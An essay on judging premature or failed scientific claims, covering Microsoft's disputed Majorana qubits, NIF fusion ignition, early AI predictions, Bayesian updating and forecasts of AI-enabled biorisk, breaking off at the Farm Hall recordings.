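On 19 February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip called Majorana 1 and said it could now create and control Majorana modes "on demand". Its press release said topological qubits could lead to useful quantum computers "in years, not decades". The company's researchers claimed much less in a paper published in *Nature* the same day. They had measured the parity of a single wire, and they warned that the measurements "do not, by themselves" show whether the states in it are topological. The journal's editors wrote in the accompanying file of reviewers' reports that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes in the devices. They had accepted the paper because it introduced a design that might be useful in later experiments with Majoranas.

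Many newspapers missed the difference. Aaronson also missed it at first, and corrected his post after readers pointed out the editors' note. Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, replied in a comment on Aaronson's post, *FAQ on Microsoft's topological qubit thing*, that his team had submitted the paper in March 2024 and had built the qubit in the year since. Aaronson accepted this explanation and said that the journal's reviewers had never considered the qubit claim, so they had neither accepted nor rejected it.

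By this explanation, the team did not misrepresent its paper in the journal, but it still announced a result before anyone could examine it. Winfried Hensinger, a physicist at the University of Sussex who works on a rival kind of qubit, told Ball that such claims are "a big no-no" in academia. Daniel Loss of the University of Basel asked why the company had not waited until it had enough for a separate publication, according to Scientific American's *Microsoft Claims Quantum-Computing Breakthrough*. Steven Simon, an Oxford theorist whom Microsoft had briefed on the new data, was not certain of the result but thought "it looks pretty good".

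Nayak presented the data in March at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Anaheim, California. His device has two parallel wires joined by a third, with a Majorana supposedly at each of the four ends. Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip* explains that the *Nature* paper reported a Z measurement, which finds the parity of one wire. That alone doesn't show that the device is a qubit, because an ordinary switch can also flip between two values. The team also needed an X measurement, which links the two wires and tests whether the device can hold a combination of 0 and 1. For this reason, a researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre in February had credited Microsoft with "roughly one half of one qubit".

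The X data were very noisy. Nayak acknowledged that nobody could see the two expected values by eye, and he relied on processing to bring them out. Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell University was not convinced that the data showed a qubit. Shabani thought it might be "some sort of a qubit", but one that the team could not control and had not shown to be topological. Rini reports these reactions in *Microsoft’s Claim of a Topological Qubit Faces Tough Questions*, along with Nayak's reply that he had never expected a single moment when everyone would be convinced. Nayak said his team's confidence came from knowing the devices and materials closely, and acknowledged that some of that knowledge was proprietary. The Wrights had a similar problem in 1906, and outsiders are entitled to give little weight to evidence they cannot see.

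Jason Alicea, a theorist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a much higher threshold for announcing a topological qubit, but he also called Microsoft's approach the best path available in the near term.

### Majorana 2 and the critique from St Andrews

In July 2025 Microsoft posted a preprint, *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements*, reporting its two kinds of measurement. No journal had published it by the following June, when the company announced a second chip, Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminium as its superconductor. According to Nayak, in *The Majorana 2 quantum processor*, the new chip's qubits last 20 seconds on average, compared with one to twelve milliseconds before, and Microsoft now expects a practical quantum computer by 2029.

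The comparison probably covers only one of the two kinds of error that a qubit needs protection against. In February 2025 Nayak said that errors appeared after about ten milliseconds in the Z measurement, which fits the old range, but after only five microseconds in the X measurement, two thousand times sooner. The announcement gives no new figure for X errors, and a long Z lifetime does not by itself make a qubit reliable.

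Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, objected that the data seemed to come from a handful of cases on one device, so a striking result could be an accident, according to Scientific American's *Microsoft’s new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem*. Jason Zander, who heads Microsoft's quantum team, said that Microsoft had needed to prove that the Majorana was real, whereas Bell Labs didn't have to prove the electron existed before inventing the transistor.

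Three weeks later, *Nature* published Legg's formal critique of the February 2025 paper, about fifteen months after he submitted it. The critique concerns the wire's energy gap, a range of energies in which the wire has no states for stray electrons to occupy. Without a gap, stray electrons could change the parity at any time. To find settings with a gap, Microsoft's researchers vary the magnetic field and the voltages, measure how the wire conducts, and run software called the topological gap protocol on the results. Legg reanalysed the measurements in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*. Microsoft had released these measurements but left them out of its paper. *Nature* published Microsoft's reply alongside the critique.

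| Legg's objection | Microsoft's reply |
| --- | --- |
| In one device, the protocol finds a gap with one junction setting and no gap with another | The protocol has a small, known rate of false positives, and the team used it only to choose where to measure |
| Errors in the code hid other regions that passed, so the team wrongly told reviewers it had tested the only one | The main error was one pixel wide and added one new region in one device; the statement covered only the range the team had explored |
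| The raw data show many low-energy states and no clear gap | Nobody can judge a gap by eye, and the junction settings can broaden a few separate states until they look like many |
| Quantum dots, small traps for electrons that can form by accident, might have produced the signal | The signal varied with the magnetic field as theory predicts and vanished when the team cut the loop; Legg has no model that reproduces it |

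Microsoft is right that the critique does not explain the parity signal, because Legg deliberately examined only the case for a gap. But Legg is right that the other regions offered an obvious test. If the protocol finds topological wires, the parity signal should appear in those regions too. If it does not appear there, something else may be producing it. Microsoft replied that measuring every region was outside the scope of the work.

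The company's account of the protocol has also shifted. In February 2025, Nayak wrote that his team had used the protocol to tune both wires into the topological phase, and gave this as the reason why the device held four Majoranas. In its 2026 reply, the company describes the protocol as "solely" a practical tuning tool.

Frolov thought *Nature* would probably have to retract the paper, according to Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, but the journal has not done so. Nayak told Reuters that disputing the technology was like arguing about whether flight is possible while standing next to an aeroplane, and asked why the critics did not take a ride. But the critics have mostly had to rely on Microsoft's own data, whereas people who doubted the Wright brothers could watch their aeroplane fly at Le Mans.

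That may be changing. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has put Microsoft in the final phase of a programme that evaluates designs for quantum computers. Nayak cites this as independent support, and it deserves some weight because the agency's experts have seen data that the critics have not. But the agency was judging whether Microsoft could plausibly build a useful machine, which is a less demanding question than whether its present devices contain Majoranas. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a centre in Maryland where the agency's staff can test Majorana 2 on site, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft will give DARPA on-site access to its latest quantum computing hardware*. Results from those tests would rely much less on Microsoft's own claims.

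The failure of Microsoft's topological qubits would still be a poor reason to give up on quantum computers, because other companies were already running experiments with up to hundreds of ordinary qubits. Aaronson estimated in 2025 that, even if Microsoft's claim was correct, topological qubits had only reached the stage that older kinds had reached 20 or 30 years earlier.

### A better experiment from the group that had retracted

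In November 2026 *Nature* published a new Majorana result from Kouwenhoven's group at Delft. For more than a decade most researchers had tried to create well-protected Majoranas before building a qubit from them. According to Infobae's *Científicos lograron controlar una pieza clave para el futuro de la computación* (2026), the Delft group has worked in the reverse order since 2022. It makes adjustable but poorly protected Majoranas, shows that they work as a qubit, and plans to improve the protection later.

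*Coherent parity oscillations in coupled minimal Kitaev chains* (Zatelli, Roovers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two short chains, each made of two quantum dots with a superconductor between them. Each chain has a Majorana at each end. The team measured the parity of the chains, connected them for a chosen number of nanoseconds and measured again. As the team increased the connection time, the chains swung between both even and both odd about 107 million times a second. Shabani had complained in 2025 that Microsoft could not control its qubit, and these swings show that kind of control.

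The team also ran a check that it could have failed. If the Majoranas are well separated, the swings should have the same frequency whether the total number of electrons is even or odd. In one pair of measurements the frequencies were 113.4 and 117.7 million swings a second, and the even and odd frequencies typically agreed to within about 5%. When the researchers moved the settings away from the point where theory predicts Majoranas, they could make the swings persist in the even case and disappear in the odd one, or the reverse.

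The swings die away after about three cycles, with a decay time of 26 nanoseconds, and the group says it has not shown topological protection. The obvious next test is whether the swings last longer in longer chains, and Bart Roovers, one of the researchers, is already working with chains of three dots.

The 2021 retraction is a reason to ask whether the group has again left out unfavourable data, and other laboratories should try to repeat the experiment. But the retraction alone does not justify dismissing this work, because the matching frequencies are much better evidence than a peak of roughly the right height. The result is weak evidence for Majoranas in Microsoft's devices, whose wires are longer, made of different materials, and supposed to have the protection that the Delft chains lack. It would be equally weak evidence against the chains if Majorana 2 turned out to contain no Majoranas.

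### The laser that missed its date

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) had a bad record well before it succeeded. Its builders started work in 1997 and finished in 2009, years late and at about three times the original cost. The laboratory then promised to try for ignition by the end of September 2012, but did not achieve it. Its computer simulations had predicted success, but the fuel reached only a third to a half of the necessary pressure.

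Stephen Bodner, who had run a competing laser-fusion programme at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had long predicted that NIF would fail. Its lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that squeeze a pellet of fuel about the size of a peppercorn. Bodner thought that instabilities would make the squeeze too uneven. He was right that NIF would not reach ignition by 2012, and uneven squeezing was a large part of the reason. In 2016 the government agency that paid for the facility reported that it was no longer sure NIF could reach ignition in its existing form.

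The failure was strong evidence against the laboratory's simulations and the pellets it was using, but weaker evidence against laser fusion itself. There was separate evidence that a small pellet could ignite if squeezed hard enough. In the 1980s American weapons scientists had tested pellets underground with X-rays from nuclear explosions, and they considered the basic question settled, although most details remain secret.

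Over the next ten years the researchers changed the pellet's shell from plastic to diamond, compressed it more evenly and got slightly more energy from the laser. A shot in August 2021 came close to ignition, though at first they could not repeat it. In December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15. Sceptics who had said only that NIF would miss its date were right, but those who had said it would never ignite had treated the 2012 designs as the only ones possible, much as Newcomb had done with flying machines.

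Ignition did not show that laser fusion could run a power plant. The 3.15 megajoules released was less than one kilowatt-hour, and the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire. A plant would need far more efficient lasers and a much larger gain from each pellet. It would also have to fire about ten times a second, using nearly a million pellets a day, whereas NIF manages about one shot a day with pellets that take weeks or months to make. Sceptics about laser power plants had been wrong about whether the fuel would ignite in a laboratory, but several of their other objections still stood. NIF's main purpose was research on nuclear weapons, so its success or failure was always an indirect test of the prospects for generating electricity.

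### Early promises about AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Early predictions about machine translation had been even more confident. In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM used a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules to translate about sixty Russian sentences, and the linguist Léon Dostert expected practical translation in some fields within three to five years. In 1966 an official US committee found that human translators were better and cheaper, and the government withdrew most of its support.

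Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much university research, asked James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, to assess AI as an outsider. In his 1973 report, he wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He gave a technical reason, the combinatorial explosion. If a chess player has thirty possible moves in each position, a program must consider 900 sequences to look two moves ahead and 729 million to look six moves ahead. Programs that solved small puzzles therefore failed on real problems. Lighthill thought automation and the study of the brain were worth pursuing, but he saw little value in the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect them.

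John McCarthy, another founder of the field, argued with Lighthill in a televised debate and later in a review. McCarthy thought Lighthill had misunderstood what AI researchers were trying to do, but admitted that not all was well with their work. The council cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI groups. American military funding also fell in the 1970s, mainly for other reasons. Congress had told the Defense Department to concentrate on research with a clear military use, and work on speech recognition had disappointed the department.

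Lighthill's report judged the promises and the search programs reasonably. Computers did not beat a world chess champion in a match until 1997, 29 years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. The report was weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because the combinatorial explosion is a problem for programs that search through possibilities, and a program that learns from examples can avoid much of that search. The computers of 1973 were also more than a billion times slower than a single modern AI chip, so nobody could have tried the later methods on a useful scale.

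The cuts made researchers cautious for a long time. Some called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, because talking about artificial intelligence risked making them look like dreamers. Much of this caution was sensible, since the excitement in the 1980s over programs that stored experts' knowledge as rules also ended in disappointment. But a researcher who learned the caution in 1975 or 1990 could easily keep it after the reasons for it had changed. The failure of a program with six rules of grammar is little evidence about one that has learned from billions of sentences.

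### When a whole field's failures count

It makes sense to give less weight to a team's claims if its earlier ones failed, particularly where outsiders have to take its word, such as on whether it has reported all its measurements or only the best ones. A premature announcement from Microsoft in 2025 makes the company's next announcement less informative, because Microsoft might make it whether or not the device worked. Results that outsiders have tested should lose much less weight. The faults of one laboratory are also no reason to distrust data from another that shares neither its people nor its methods.

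Failures are evidence against the technology itself when many separate teams fail for the same reason. Frolov makes this argument about Majoranas. He told Reuters that neither Microsoft nor anyone else had laid a foundation of reliable experiments, and that different critics kept challenging the papers "at the very basic level". The shared problem is that ordinary defects can imitate the signals expected from Majoranas. This was a good reason to doubt any new Majorana claim that relied on the old kind of signal. It is a weaker reason to doubt the Delft chains, because the researchers can adjust them piece by piece and check whether the signal changes as it should.

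Teams are often less independent than they look. Groups that use the same material or copy the same analysis may all repeat the same mistake. Legg thanks both Frolov and Kouwenhoven for discussions in his acknowledgements, which shows how small this field is. Published failures also come mostly from teams that had promised something, because a group that quietly drops an idea seldom announces it.

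Fusion research in the 1950s and 1960s is a clearer case of shared failure. American, British and Soviet teams built many kinds of magnetic device to hold hot gas, and in most of them the gas escaped far faster than theory had predicted. This was good evidence that fusion power was further away than people had hoped. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported much higher temperatures, around ten million degrees, in a ring-shaped device called a tokamak. Western physicists doubted them, partly because so many machines had failed. The British had announced fusion in one of their machines in 1958 and withdrawn the claim within months. In 1969 a British team took a laser to Moscow, measured the temperature itself and confirmed the Soviet figure. Laboratories around the world then switched to tokamaks. The new design leaked much less, but it did not remove the other obstacles to a power plant, and no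 tokamak has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

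## Calculating how far to revise

The engineer's machine had about an 8% chance of arriving within five years, or a little under 2% in any one of those years. A reader who sees it announced in 2027 has to estimate how likely the machine is to work, and then decide what its early arrival implies about later stages, such as a product. A short calculation shows which guesses matter most.

### Whether the report is true

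Bayes' rule follows from counting the same thing in two ways. Call the claim that the machine works H, and the announcement E. The chance that the machine works and the team announces it is

P(E) × P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H)

The same equation holds with "not H", the machine doesn't work, in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E) and leaves

odds after the announcement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

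where the odds are the chance that the machine works divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the likelihood ratio is P(E given H) divided by P(E given not H).

Suppose the prior probability that a team has a working machine is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A team with a working machine would announce it with probability 0.9 rather than 1, because it might prefer secrecy. A reliable team would announce a machine that didn't work with probability 0.05, and an unreliable one with probability 0.3.

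| | Reliable team | Unreliable team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio of the announcement | 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 | 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 |
| Odds after the announcement | 18 to 49 | 3 to 49 |
| Probability that the machine works | 27% | 6% |
| After one independent replication | 88% | 55% |
| After two | 99% | 96% |

If 20 of 1,000 claims like this one are true, the reliable team announces 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 false ones, so only 18 of its 67 announcements (27%) are right. This surprises many people, because the team announces so small a share of the false claims.

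The last two rows give each replication a likelihood ratio of 20, which would suit an outside laboratory that reports success 80% of the time when the machine works and 4% of the time when it doesn't. The replication must also be able to fail. The second video of LK-99 standing up over a magnet had a likelihood ratio close to one. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so an intuitive estimate would probably put the two teams' announcements too close together.

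The two false-announcement rates should come from the teams' records, but the 2% prior is harder to defend. The reliable team's announcement raises a prior of 0.5% to 8%, and a prior of 10% to 67%. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook, describes the statistician I. J. Good's suggestion for finding one's prior, which is to imagine how much evidence it would take to feel completely undecided and work backwards. For someone who would be undecided after the reliable team's announcement and one independent replication, the combined likelihood ratio is 18 × 20, or 360, so the prior odds are 1 to 360, or about 0.3%. If the same person had claimed a prior of 2%, they would need to correct at least one of the two answers.

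### Why spectacular data may fail to convince

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the same chapter, Jaynes applies Bayes' rule to a published report of telepathy, in which a woman tried to guess cards with a one-in-five chance of success each time. Over 37,100 guesses, chance predicts 7,420 correct answers, give or take 77. She reportedly got 9,410. That result is about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if she could guess at that rate than if she was guessing blindly. Jaynes's prior for telepathy was about one in ten billion, and although a likelihood ratio of that size would overwhelm it, he still didn't believe in her powers.

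His reason was that the calculation had left out a third explanation. The experimenters might have kept poor records or dropped her bad days, or she might have used a small mirror. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including honest mistakes. Each could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. Blind guessing is now so improbable that it drops out of the sum, which leaves

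P(telepathy given the report) ≈ P(telepathy) ÷ [P(telepathy) + P(deception)]

The number of cards no longer appears in the calculation. If the prior probability of deception was one in a thousand, the report raises it to near certainty, and raises the probability of telepathy from one in ten billion to one in ten million. Collecting another 37,000 guesses in the same way would barely change either probability.

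The likelihood ratio for the announcement of a new machine has a similar ceiling. Even if a team with a working machine was certain to announce it, the ratio could not exceed 20 (1 ÷ 0.05) for the reliable team or just over three for the unreliable one. The ceiling rises with anything that makes a false announcement less probable, such as sealed answers or a visit by outsiders who bring their own instruments, but not with a more impressive performance figure.

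Doubters can reason correctly and still be wrong if they start from a bad prior. Jaynes had met such doubters himself. He and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a way of measuring frequencies in noisy signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed a claimed improvement of 50% at once. At first they did not believe the real figure, because they thought it likelier that the pair were charlatans than that any method could be so good. The two won people over by giving away their programs so that doubters could try them on data they chose themselves. Jaynes also recalls that educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed meteorites as folklore, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study.

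In a later passage, reproduced in the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009), Jaynes writes that if deception seems likelier than the claim, hearing the claim has "the opposite effect" from the one intended. A reader of the blog objected that even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to assert something if it is true, so his assertion should never lower its probability. That is correct whenever the likelihood ratio is above one, as it was for the telepathy report, but the ratio can fall below one. Suppose a team with a working machine would go straight to a press conference only 20% of the time, because it would usually publish a paper first, while a team with a doubtful machine and impatient investors would do so 30% of the time. The press conference then has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds, and the 2% probability falls to 1.3%.

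### Two readers who move apart

Two people who both begin at 2% can end up at 27% and 6% after reading the same press release, because one trusts the team and the other doesn't. XYZ Homework's textbook *Statistical Inference for Everyone* works through a starker case adapted from Jaynes. A man announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers had both been 90% sure that it was safe, and both are certain he would speak up if it wasn't. One thinks there is only a 1% chance that he would say this about a safe drug, and drops from 90% to 8%. The other puts the chance at 99% and stays at 90%. Both have calculated correctly, but their only evidence is that the man made the claim, and they disagree about how far to trust him.

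Jaynes thought that scientists usually escape this problem because they have good reason to trust one another's experiments. He wrote that a reported experiment turns out to be wrong only about once in a decade. That estimate was much too low. The Majorana paper of 2018 and the LK-99 claim of 2023 were only five years apart, in the physics of materials alone.

More evidence should eventually bring the two readers together. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, which says that two people who update by Bayes' rule will come to agree about future events if they see the same complete and endless run of evidence and neither began with a dogmatic prior. A reader who gives the machine a probability of exactly zero has a dogmatic prior, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The theorem also assumes an endless run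 of evidence, which nobody has. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) summarises work by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, who showed that people can share evidence, reason correctly and still go on disagreeing.

In the example, the gap between the two readers' estimates grows from 21 percentage points after the announcement to 33 after one replication, then shrinks to three after a second. Growing disagreement just after the first replication is therefore poor evidence that either reader is being stubborn.

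### What an early milestone implies about the next one

Suppose outsiders have now confirmed that the machine works. Whether later stages will also come early depends on why this one did. Progress in the field may be faster than people thought, or this may have been a lucky success in a slow field.

A simple model has two possible worlds. In the slow one a milestone takes 50 years on average, and in the fast one it takes 10. Before the demonstration, the reader gives the slow world a probability of 80% and the fast world 20%. The arrival rate in each world is constant, so if the average wait is m years, the chance of a milestone within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m).

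| | Slow world | Fast world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wait for a milestone | 50 years | 10 years |
| Starting probability of this world | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a milestone within 3 years | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Probability of this world if one arrives within 3 years | 47% | 53% |
| Probability of this world if none arrives in 20 years | 95% | 5% |

The milestone was about 4.5 times as probable in the fast world, so the odds of being in that world rise from 1:4 to slightly better than even. The chance of another milestone in the next ten years is 18% in the slow world and 63% in the fast one. Weighting these by the reader's probability for each world gives a 27% chance before the demonstration and 42% after it. Twenty years without any milestone would instead have lowered the chance to 20%.

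An increase from 27% to 42% is large enough to change a research budget, but the next milestone will still more likely than not take over ten years. On these figures, someone would be revising too far if they concluded that everything else will come early because the first thing did, and not far enough if they dismissed the demonstration as an isolated fluke.

These calculations assume that the demonstration is real. A reader who has seen only the reliable team's announcement, and is 27% sure that it is true, should average the forecasts for a true and a false report, weighted by that probability. The chance of a further milestone within ten years is then about 30%, rising to about 40% after one independent replication. The average is rough because the two models start from different chances of an early success, but most of the revision should clearly wait for the replication.

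### Easy milestones and forgotten ones

The two-world model treats every milestone as equally hard and independent of the others, but researchers usually attempt the easy ones first. If the machine's first demonstration would have taken ten years on average even in the slow world, and five in the fast one, its arrival within three years raises the probability of the fast world only from 20% to 30%. Milestones can also depend on one another, since a demonstration may attract money and rivals that speed up the next step. But the next step may instead need an idea unrelated to the demonstration, as mass-producing fuel pellets for laser fusion probably does.

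Definitions can also shift, often unintentionally. Suppose ten milestones were outstanding, each with the waits in the table, and the reader pays attention to whichever one makes the news. The chance that at least one of the ten arrives within three years is 45% in the slow world and 95% in the fast one, so learning this raises the probability of the fast world to 34%, well short of 53%. If the reader then finds that none of the other nine has arrived, the probability drops to 11%, lower than where it started, because a fast world would probably have produced two or three by then. Using an early success as evidence therefore requires a list of milestones written before the success, and a count of those still missing.

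There are also more than two possible worlds. A world in which the machine can never work deserves some probability before a confirmed demonstration and none after it. The 80% and 20% are invented. A reader who began with 5% on the fast world would reach 19% after the milestone, and one who began with 50% would reach 82%. The model can be used to check whether a person's revision follows from their starting beliefs, but it cannot supply those beliefs.

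### Waiting without an arrival

The same formula explains when a rolling date is justified. If the arrival rate is constant and known, the chance of waiting at least another t years, after s years with no arrival, is

e^(−(s+t)/m) ÷ e^(−s/m) = e^(−t/m)

The years already spent waiting cancel out, so the forecast of the time remaining should stay the same. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) gives an example from human lifespans. People over 110 have roughly an even chance of surviving another year, whatever their exact age, so a woman of 114 can expect to live as many more years as a woman of 111.

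But forecasters rarely know the rate, and if they are unsure of it, the expected wait should grow with every empty year. In the two-world model, with the wait beginning in 2026:

| Years without a milestone | Probability of the fast world | Expected further wait | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 42 years | 2068 |
| 10 | 10% | 46 years | 2082 |
| 20 | 5% | 48 years | 2094 |
| 40 | 1% | 50 years | 2116 |

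Here the expected date moves away faster than time passes. The expected wait levels off at 50 years because the model includes no slower rate. For someone less sure of the slowest possible rate, the wait should keep growing. The extreme case is Lindy's law, which *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) writes as an expected further duration proportional to the time already elapsed. The law usually describes how long existing technologies will survive, but the same arithmetic also fits the wait for a new one.

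Lindy's law fits the old joke about fusion surprisingly well. A reactor that is always as many years away as the programmes are old follows the law with a constant of one. Someone who knew only how long work on fusion had gone on could have made the same forecasts without any error of reasoning. The forecasters deserve criticism for claiming to know much more than that.

Such rules go wrong when a forecaster has more information. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist, proposed a similar rule, under which something that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting another T. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises his rule for ignoring time scales that people already know. A person's life, for instance, has a long period of low risk and then ends fairly quickly. A power plant with a finished design also has a known time scale, so it should have a fixed date. If the date slips,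 either the builders are late or the remaining steps were not as well known as they thought.

### Revisions that anyone could have foreseen

A scientist's probability should already include every change she can predict. Suppose she gives a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2035, but because the field keeps surprising her, the average of the probabilities she expects to give a year from now is 30%. She should then say 30% today. The two-world model is consistent with this rule. There is a 9.8% chance that a milestone arrives within three years, which would raise the probability of the fast world to 53%. If none arrives, that probability falls to 16%. The average of 53% and 16%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 20%, the same as the reader's starting probability.

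A run of revisions in the same direction is therefore an imperfect warning sign. In the model, the reader's next revision is a small step down about nine times in ten, and the rare jump upwards balances these steps. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances a little, and a gaffe would end them. An honest observer's probability can therefore creep upwards for months, so a single record of this kind can never prove that the observer is reasoning badly.

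A series of large revisions in the same direction is suspicious, because large revisions are supposed to be surprises. If a forecaster gives each of three unrelated milestones a 5% chance and all three arrive, that outcome had a 1 in 8,000 chance by the forecaster's own estimates. A sensible revision after the first two arrived would have raised the estimated chance of the third.

Augenblick and Rabin turned the underlying rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right probability was. Let p be a person's probability today and q the probability tomorrow. They measure the movement as (q − p)², and the uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A little algebra gives

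movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

If q equals p on average, as it should, the right-hand side averages zero. So over many forecasts, a person who reasons well should change her mind exactly as much as she becomes more certain.

For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads begins at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is ¼ × ¾, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

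The two economists applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than the growth in their certainty could justify. Forecasters who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests habit more than bad luck. On a large sports betting market, however, movement and growth in certainty were nearly equal once the researchers had removed very rapid price changes.

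The test can detect whether a scientist's forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, but it can miss a steady drift towards one outcome. A steady climb from 10% to 50% counts as too much movement, but continuing to 90% counts as too little, and the two largely cancel. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at catching this kind of drift. The simplest is to average the changes in forecasts across many questions and see whether the result is near zero. One person's forecasts about one technology will seldom include enough changes for that.

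The test also needs probabilities, but scientists mostly give dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no pattern of changes in an expected value, such as a date, can be called improbable unless we know how widely the person thought it might vary. Moving a forecast from 2060 to 2047 may reflect a huge surprise for someone who was confident of 2060, but a trivial one for someone who thought any date from 2030 to 2150 was plausible. Yearly answers to "What is the chance that this exists by 2035?" are much easier to judge.

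### Stating the revision in advance

Choosing the numbers before the evidence arrives is the best protection against adjusting a calculation to suit the conclusion. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute did this for a question about AI and biological weapons. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, and asked them how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios about what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turned out to be able to do.

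One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and fixing failed experiments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test by early 2026. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested the virologists and compared their results with those of existing models. OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

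The two risk figures also suggest that the experts put the chance of a model passing by early 2026 at 20% or less. The 0.3% should be an average of the risk if a model passes, 1.5%, and the risk if none does, weighted by the chance of each. Even if the risk without a pass were zero, a chance above 20% would push the average above 0.3%. The medians of 46 people's answers don't have to fit together exactly, but these do fit with what most of them said about dates.

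By their own figures, the experts should therefore have revised their estimate of the risk to about 1.5% in the spring of 2025. The median expert had put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

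How much the test result should count is debatable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The non-profit group Active Site tested something closer to that ability by giving 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus. Of the novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had the models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

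For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results before they came out. The median forecasts were 12% and 27%, so most participants had expected the models to help far more than they did. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. When 65 of the participants answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain every change. Lowering the estimate made sense because the models had proved less useful than expected, and a small change was reasonable because the trial tested the models of summer 2025, while the question was about 2028. Participants also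 said that if a repeat in 2026 found success rates of 25% with the models and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

Their starting figure is harder to explain. This panel first answered after o3 had matched the virologists, yet its median was only 0.3%. The earlier panel had given the same median before the result and had said that such a result would raise it to five times that figure. The new panel's question was even slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. But these were different people, and some may have given the test little weight from the beginning. They may also have thought that a model could pass it in 2025 without the other advances that the earlier experts had expected to accompany a pass. To find out whether anyone failed to revise as they had said they would, the institute would have to ask the original 68 participants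 the 2028 question again.

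## Telling a real revision from a defence of the old view

Scientists seldom say in advance how much a piece of evidence would change their minds, so others usually have to judge a revision by what the scientists say afterwards, when they have reputations to protect. An unusually candid record of such explanations comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946 and secretly recorded their conversations.

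### Heisenberg's week at Farm Hall

The ten included Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the most influential physicist in Germany's wartime uranium project. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, a defence of Heisenberg by a former colleague, Gottstein (2016) writes that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, and so was beyond Germany's means during the war and probably beyond its enemies' too.

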